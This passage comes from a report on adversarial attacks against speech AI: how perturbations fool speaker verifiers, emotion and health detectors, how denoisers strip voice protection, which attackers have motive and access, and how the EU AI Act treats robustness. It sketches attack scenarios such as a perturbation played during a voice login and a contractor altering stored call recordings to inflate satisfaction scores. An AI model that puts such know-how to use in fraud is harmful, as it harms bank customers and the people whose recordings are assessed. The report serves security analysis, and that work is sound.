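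The trained generator's perturbations were much easier to remove than the gradient attack's, probably because another network can learn the patterns the generator produces. When Chen and colleagues trained a generator on its own, a separately trained remover still cut the equal error rate for men from 24.0% to 1.5%, so joint training with a remover does not fully explain the difference. The separately trained remover did not fully restore the waveform, however.

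If a protection app is released to the public, an analyst could download it, run it on thousands of recordings and train a denoiser to remove its perturbations. Fast generators suit such an app best, but their perturbations are also the easiest to remove. Denoisers trained on English speech also worked on Mandarin, where the best one cut the equal error rate for men from 34.3% to 2.9%.

### The recording stays while the models improve

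A speaker who publishes a protected recording needs the protection to last, whereas an attacker who fools a bank's speaker verifier may need to succeed only once. Analysts can keep a copy of the recording, wait for better models and try as many as they like, and the speaker can't update that copy. If a perturbation had a 90% chance of working against each new model, independently of the others, its chance of working against all of ten models would be about 35%.

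Voice anonymisation, another kind of protection, shows how quickly this can happen. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (Panariello, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested two anonymisers that replace a speaker's voice with an artificial one. Against the standard attack from a 2024 research competition, their equal error rates were 30.3% and 34.3%. Against the 2026 version, which adds WavLM, the same anonymisers had rates of 14.3% and 21.3%.

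Panariello and colleagues tried to protect known recordings of a speaker. To identify who is speaking in an anonymous recording, an analyst normally passes a known recording of the suspected speaker through the same anonymiser and compares the two. Adding a perturbation to the known recording can make the anonymiser turn it into largely unintelligible speech, which is of no use for the comparison. A perturbation about 34 decibels below the speech raised the equal error rate for the weaker anonymiser from 14.3% to 44.5% against the 2026 attack.

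It can even help people whose anonymised speech is already public, if the analyst has no clean recording of them. But DAP, a purifier trained on attacked speech, removed almost all of the protection at that noise level.

Imperfect protection may still be useful against a mass search. If an analyst used ResNet100 to compare one recording with those of 100,000 other people, they would get about 580 false matches at its error rate for unprotected speech. With the any-to-any perturbation, they would get about 7,000 if they didn't try to remove it. An employer comparing an anonymous complaint with recordings of ten employees would get less than one false match on average, so the same perturbation would do little to protect the person who complained.

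## What security risks follow for the people and organisations that use these systems?

Voice login carries the clearest risk, because an impostor supplies the audio and can steal money if the system accepts it. Attacks on judgements of emotion, honesty or health are less likely to be worth the effort, because the people who could alter the recording often have no reason to, or have an easier way to get the result they want. No public report appears to describe an adversarial perturbation used against any of these systems outside an experiment, though an attack on an emotion or health score could easily be mistaken for an ordinary error.

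### Who could gain, and could they reach the audio?

An attacker needs a motive for causing a wrong output and a way to change the sound before it reaches the model. The table shows whether an attacker would have both in seven uses of these systems.

| Use | Who controls the audio | Who gains from a wrong output | Access the attacker needs | What the error causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice login | The caller | An impostor | A way to add sound to the call | A stranger enters the account |
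| Call-centre emotion analysis | Customer and agent during the call, the company or a contractor afterwards | A customer who wants faster service, or a contractor paid by satisfaction scores | A phone line, or the stored files | Poor service or an unfair staff rating |
| Job interviews | The applicant in a remote interview, then the employer | The applicant or a rival | The applicant's computer, or the stored file | The employer hires or rejects the wrong person |
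| Deception detection | Police or border guards | A liar, or an official who wants an accusation | The interview room, or the stored file | Officials believe a lie or accuse an honest person |
| Clinical screening | The clinic, or a patient who records at home | A patient who hides or feigns illness, or someone who wants to discredit them | The patient's phone, or the stored file | A missed or false diagnosis |
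| Driver monitoring | The vehicle's maker or owner | A driver who wants no alerts, or a saboteur | The vehicle's cabin or software | A missed or false alert |
| Research databases | Contributors, then the database's managers | Anyone with a stake in the findings | Permission to upload or edit files | False findings or a faulty model |

Access to the audio is rarely enough for an attacker, since the strongest attacks also require the model's parameters. A job applicant seldom knows which model an employer uses and gets only one interview. A bank can lock an account after a few failed logins, which rules out attacks that need hundreds of queries. Attacks become easier if a company builds its system on an openly available encoder, because anyone can download the encoder and use it to prepare a perturbation. But when Wu and colleagues attacked the encoder alone, only about a fifth of the emotion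 labels changed.

### Which of these systems are in use?

Some banks have used voice login for years. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox reported in Vice that he had accessed his own Lloyds Bank account with a synthetic copy of his voice. The European Commission's published examples explaining the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, include identity checks for people who phone their bank and a front door that unlocks after a voice check. These examples show which uses regulators have in mind, but they don't show that any particular company runs such a system.

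There is better evidence that call centres use emotion analysis. According to UC Today's trade article *EU AI Act Shock*, a modern contact centre typically uses a single voice analytics engine to process both sides of the call. This is a journalist's description, not a survey finding, but at least one user has been named. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* recounts a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken data protection law by using AI to recognise the emotions of employees and customers. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice analysis.

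There is less evidence for the other uses. Facchinetti and colleagues say an attack could do harm in job interviews and police inquiries, but they do not name an employer or police force that uses such a system. The European Commission describes border guards using software to analyse a traveller's behaviour during an interview, but also as an illustration. The health detectors in the attack experiments were research models trained on small datasets.

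Driver monitoring may not involve speech. The system in the Commission's example uses cameras and motion detectors to follow the driver's posture, face and gaze, so altered speech would have no effect on it. Facchinetti and colleagues cite earlier research that combined the sound of a driver's voice with the words spoken, but a tired driver alone in a car may say nothing for hours.

Some of the research databases in use draw on material that outsiders supply. Anyone who publishes a podcast could in principle get altered speech into a corpus made of podcast clips.

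### Speakers who attack their own assessment

Gong and Poellabauer describe the most convincing published scenario, in which a burglar speaks to a smart lock, adds a perturbation and enters the house. It is convincing because the burglar controls the sound and gains directly from the error. Zhang and colleagues also showed, in a meeting-room test, that a nearby laptop can play the perturbation while the impostor talks.

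That test assumed full knowledge of the speaker model, and the impostor also needed a recording of the victim to compute the perturbation. Someone with such a recording could instead try to clone the victim's voice, which requires no knowledge of the lock. For a burglar, breaking a window may also be easier. A remote attack on a bank is more attractive because the attacker might be able to use the same preparation against many customers without visiting their homes.

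A job applicant in a remote interview has unusually good access to the audio, because software on the applicant's computer can alter the sound before the employer receives it. The software would have to use a universal perturbation, and the applicant would have to trust that a perturbation made on another model would also work on the employer's model. If it failed, the applicant could do worse than with no attack.

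Facchinetti and colleagues imagine a different interview, in which the system mistakes an applicant's anxiety for hostility. This is more plausible as an ordinary mistake than as an attack. The applicant wouldn't cause the error on purpose. A rival might want to, but would need access to the applicant's computer or the employer's files, and would usually have to beat several other applicants too.

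Patients may want to seem healthier or sicker than they are. A pilot might hide signs of depression to keep a licence, while someone claiming compensation might want to appear ill. Patients who record themselves at home could alter the audio file before submitting it. In an interview, it is easier for them to change their answers than the audio, and the depression system built by Tang and colleagues relied almost entirely on the words.

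One of the Commission's examples is call-centre software that detects a customer's anger to decide when to pass the call to a human agent. For a customer who wants a human agent, the best attack on this software is to shout, which needs no technology.

A suspect in a police interview has a strong motive to make lies pass for truth but almost no control over the recording. The police might notice if the suspect played a sound from a hidden loudspeaker. The suspect has more freedom on the phone, but the attack that Schoof and colleagues imagined for a monitored line also requires access to the training data.

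### Attacks by someone else

A third party can't tell the victim how to speak, so they have to alter the victim's audio. Four of the five scenarios that Facchinetti and colleagues list describe harm to the person assessed, and the fifth describes a nuisance, but none of them identifies an attacker:

- **An irritated customer whom the system labels happy.** A contractor that runs the call centre could gain from this if the client pays for satisfied customers.
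- **A depressed patient whom the system labels healthy.** An outsider would need access to the clinic's recordings and a reason to harm that patient. The patient's own motive to hide an illness is easier to imagine.
- **A virtual assistant that answers in the wrong tone.** The result is confusion and annoyance, and it is hard to see who would pay for it.
- **A truthful suspect whom the system labels a liar.** A corrupt official could want this and might have the access, but could also misreport the result without touching the audio.
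- **An anxious applicant whom the system labels hostile.** A rival has a motive but rarely the access.

Perelli and colleagues describe forged recordings that make a healthy person appear ill, for example to damage a public figure's reputation or to harass someone. Attackers can easily download public figures' speeches for this purpose.

Someone who wants to spread a false diagnosis can invent one without altering any speech. Altering the speech helps only if other people are likely to check the claim by running the clip through a detector. A perturbation could then make the detector return the false diagnosis while the speaker still sounds normal. A journalist could expose the forgery by running the detector on the original broadcast.

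### Cheaper ways to get the same result

Someone who wants a different emotion label could act instead. The recognisers that Facchinetti and colleagues trained usually gave acted speech the intended label. This suggests that a competent performer could choose the label without knowing anything about the model, though most people are not actors. Acting also changes what human listeners hear, which is an advantage in a job interview because the applicant wants to impress the interviewers too.

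An impostor can try to pass a voice login with a recording or a clone of the victim's voice. A recording fails if the bank asks the caller to read out random digits, but a clone can say any digits, and Cox's experiment shows that at least one bank's check accepted a clone. Making a clone requires only some of the victim's speech and a synthesis tool, not the full knowledge of the verifier that some perturbations need. Software that detects synthetic speech can catch a clone, though an attacker might add a perturbation to evade it.

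Changing the pitch of a recording takes a few seconds in an audio editor, and it misled the voice disorder detectors that Perelli and colleagues tested. Adults who want to seem younger and teenagers who want to seem older could try the same method on a system that estimates age from the voice. But people can usually hear a large change of pitch.

These methods are cheap, need no access to the model and often work well enough. A perturbation is useful mainly when the attacker can't use these methods because the voice belongs to someone else, people will also listen to the recording, or a security check blocks recordings and clones.

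### Altering thousands of stored recordings

A perturbation helps an attacker most when they can alter many stored files. Suppose a contractor runs a call centre and sends its recordings to the client, whose software labels each customer satisfied or dissatisfied. The client pays a bonus if the software labels at least 80% of 10,000 monthly calls satisfied, and this month it would label 78% satisfied without tampering. The contractor needs to change 200 of the 2,200 dissatisfied labels, so a perturbation that works on one recording in ten would be enough.

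Acting can't help the contractor, because the customers have already spoken. Replacing their voices with clones would take effort, and anyone who listened to a sample of the calls might notice. A faint perturbation would leave the words unchanged and the customers' moods sounding the same to a listener, and a generator as fast as STAA-Net could process 100,000 clips in about 17 minutes.

Gong and Poellabauer warn of a similar risk in research. They expect analysts to increasingly use machine learning to extract information from large speech databases, such as recordings from household devices, and altered recordings could make their conclusions false. The size of the effect depends on how many files the attacker controls. If a recogniser labels 20% of a database angry, and an attacker alters another 5% of the recordings so that they are also labelled angry, the apparent share of angry speech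 rises to 25%. That difference might matter to a company with a stake in the result, and no individual clip would sound suspicious.

Altered recordings can also damage a model that researchers train on the database, though attackers usually use a backdoor attack for that. In either case, a database manager can detect later tampering by computing a checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes) when each recording arrives. These checksums don't detect changes that a contributor makes before uploading, so in the call-centre example the contractor would have to create the checksums during the calls, on equipment that the client controls.

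### Why an attack might never come to light

Cox tested his own bank's voice login with a cloned voice, not an adversarial attack, and got into his account. The absence of known adversarial attacks on voice login is moderately good evidence that they are rare, because a customer who loses money will complain and the bank will usually have a record of the call. But an investigator who found that the caller had passed the voice check might blame a clone without looking for a perturbation.

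The absence of known attacks on emotion scores is very weak evidence that none have happened. The customer doesn't usually see the label, and nobody suffers an obvious loss when software labels an irritated person as happy. Even someone who saw the label would have no document to check it against. Recognisers also make so many mistakes on ordinary speech that one more would not prompt an investigation.

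Doctors can check a health score against medical tests, but these may come months or years later. By then, the clinic may have deleted the recording to protect the patient's privacy, or the manufacturer may have updated the model. A doctor who discovers the illness will probably conclude that the detector missed it, as such detectors often do.

To show that an attack took place, an investigator would ideally have the original recording, the altered one and the exact version of the model. Few organisations have a reason to keep all three for a system they don't expect anyone to attack. An organisation could improve its chances by storing checksums made at the microphone and logging the model version with each score. It would then at least know whether someone had changed the file.

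### Emotion recognition at work and in education

The AI Act prohibits one of the applications in the table, the use of AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*). According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as the voice or face. It therefore doesn't cover software that infers emotion from a written transcript.

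The Commission's non-binding guidelines interpret the ban as extending to hiring, and HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that they also cover probation. The emotion-scoring interview that Facchinetti and colleagues imagine would therefore be illegal in the EU even if nobody attacked it.

The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve an approved medical device, and general monitoring for stress or burnout doesn't qualify. The safety exception covers protecting life and health but not property, so an employer couldn't use it to look for fraud. Pain and fatigue count as physical states, not emotions, so employers can still detect tiredness in pilots or professional drivers.

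A call centre may not track its employees' emotions by voice but may track its customers', according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. HRD reports that employees' emotions may also be tracked for their personal training if the results don't go to the people responsible for human resources. A company whose software analyses both sides of a call has to separate the two sides. UC Today puts the maximum fine for breaking the ban at 7% of worldwide turnover.

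The EU AI Act's ban leaves some cases unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. Speech language models fit that description. The forum also notes that the ban mentions emotions but not intentions, although the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes both. According to its *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any enforcement action under the Act's prohibitions by early 2026, a year after the ban took effect.

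### A duty to resist adversarial examples

The Act explicitly mentions adversarial attacks in its requirements for high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must make these systems resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This covers both the perturbations and the backdoors that researchers have tested on speech.

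A separate paragraph of the article also requires resilience to ordinary errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, likewise distinguishes changes that an adversary causes from natural shifts in the data.

Article 15 sets no maximum success rate for attacks and specifies no test, though the Commission is to encourage benchmarks. A job applicant or patient who alters their own voice may not count as an "unauthorised third party", but the wording on adversarial inputs applies regardless of who makes them.

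Article 15's wording also covers recordings that speakers have perturbed to avoid analysis, because these too are inputs designed to make a model err. The law does not distinguish between a fraudster and a customer who doesn't want a company to analyse her mood. A developer could reasonably cite the article as a reason to build a purifier that removes such protection.

The duty doesn't cover identity verification, the use with the clearest risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A bank's voice login and Gong and Poellabauer's smart lock therefore don't count as high-risk, although other security laws may apply to them. Systems that only estimate age or sex usually don't count either, because EU data protection law doesn't treat those traits as sensitive.

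The Act does class these uses of speech as high-risk:

- Emotion recognition where the Act doesn't ban it, such as the analysis of customers' voices.
- Matching a voice against a database of known people without their active involvement. Police may not take a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of such a match alone, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explains, which limits what a forged match could do.
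- Lie detectors and similar tools at borders.
- Sorting people by health on the basis of biometric data. The Commission's example uses patients' gait to detect early signs of disease, and a system that did the same with their voices would seem to fit.

### Dates and medical devices

Developers don't yet have to comply with Article 15. The high-risk rules were due to apply to emotion recognition from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation gives delayed technical standards as one reason.

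| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that a system is recognising their emotions | 2 August 2026 |
| Robustness duty for the high-risk uses listed above | 2 December 2027 |
| Robustness duty for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review confirms that the Omnibus kept the duty to notify people. That duty may help expose errors, because people can't dispute an emotion score they don't know exists.

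A company that starts selling call-centre software before December 2027 has to meet the high-risk rules only if it later makes significant changes to the design. High-risk systems already on the market and meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An emotion recogniser with no defence against adversarial examples could therefore stay in lawful use for years.

Voice-based detectors of disease may also count as medical devices. The Act's high-risk rules still apply directly to medical devices after the Omnibus, but only to those that need an assessment by an outside body. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit particular requirements where the law on a product already gives equivalent protection, so it isn't settled how much of Article 15 device makers will have to follow separately. Companies that meet the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products can count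 that towards Article 15 where the requirements overlap.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices that lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats manufacturers should consider. Model evasion is another name for an attack with adversarial examples, so a company seeking approval for a voice-based detector has some official reason to test its product against such attacks.

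### Is low validity the larger problem?

A system is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. The recitals of the AI Act, which set out its reasons, justify the emotion ban partly by the weak scientific basis of emotion recognition, including its limited reliability and its poor performance across different people and situations. On this view, attacks are a distraction, since a system that can't tell what people feel will harm them even without an attacker.

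In a call centre, a recogniser's ordinary errors can far outnumber those an attacker causes. If a recogniser were right 66% of the time, like the wav2vec 2.0 model that Chang and colleagues tested on IEMOCAP, it would mislabel 34,000 of 100,000 calls. An attacker who altered 1,000 of those 100,000 calls could add at most about 660 wrong labels. A company would therefore reduce the harm from wrong labels far more by improving the recogniser, or by no longer using it, than by defending it against attack.

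An emotion recogniser could score perfectly on a test corpus and still be invalid. If actors supplied the training data, the labels record the emotion each actor was told to portray. A model trained on them may become very good at detecting what people display, which isn't always what they feel. A speaker can therefore fool such a model by acting, and adversarial training wouldn't fix this.

An attacker can choose a victim and push every error in the same direction, whereas random errors are spread over everyone and partly cancel out. Suppose an employer outside the EU rates an agent by the average score of 400 calls, and each score has a typical random error of one point. The typical random error in the average would be only about 0.05 points. An attacker who lowered every score by 0.3 points would shift the average by six times that amount, although no single score would look odd.

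This reply is correct, but ordinary errors don't always cancel out. A recogniser that mistakes a particular accent for irritation will lower every score of an agent with that accent, just as the attacker would. Such a bias requires no access, skill or motive, so it is probably much more common than an attack.

Doubts about validity apply much less to speaker verification. Whether a caller is the account holder has a definite answer, and the verifier that Zhang and colleagues attacked rarely made errors on unaltered speech. Deliberate attacks can therefore cause a large share of the harm in voice login. Buyers of systems that judge emotion or deception should ask for evidence that the system works on people like those it will assess before asking how well it resists attack. Health detectors need both kinds of evidence, because doctors can check whether a patient is ill, and a hidden illness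 can do serious harm.
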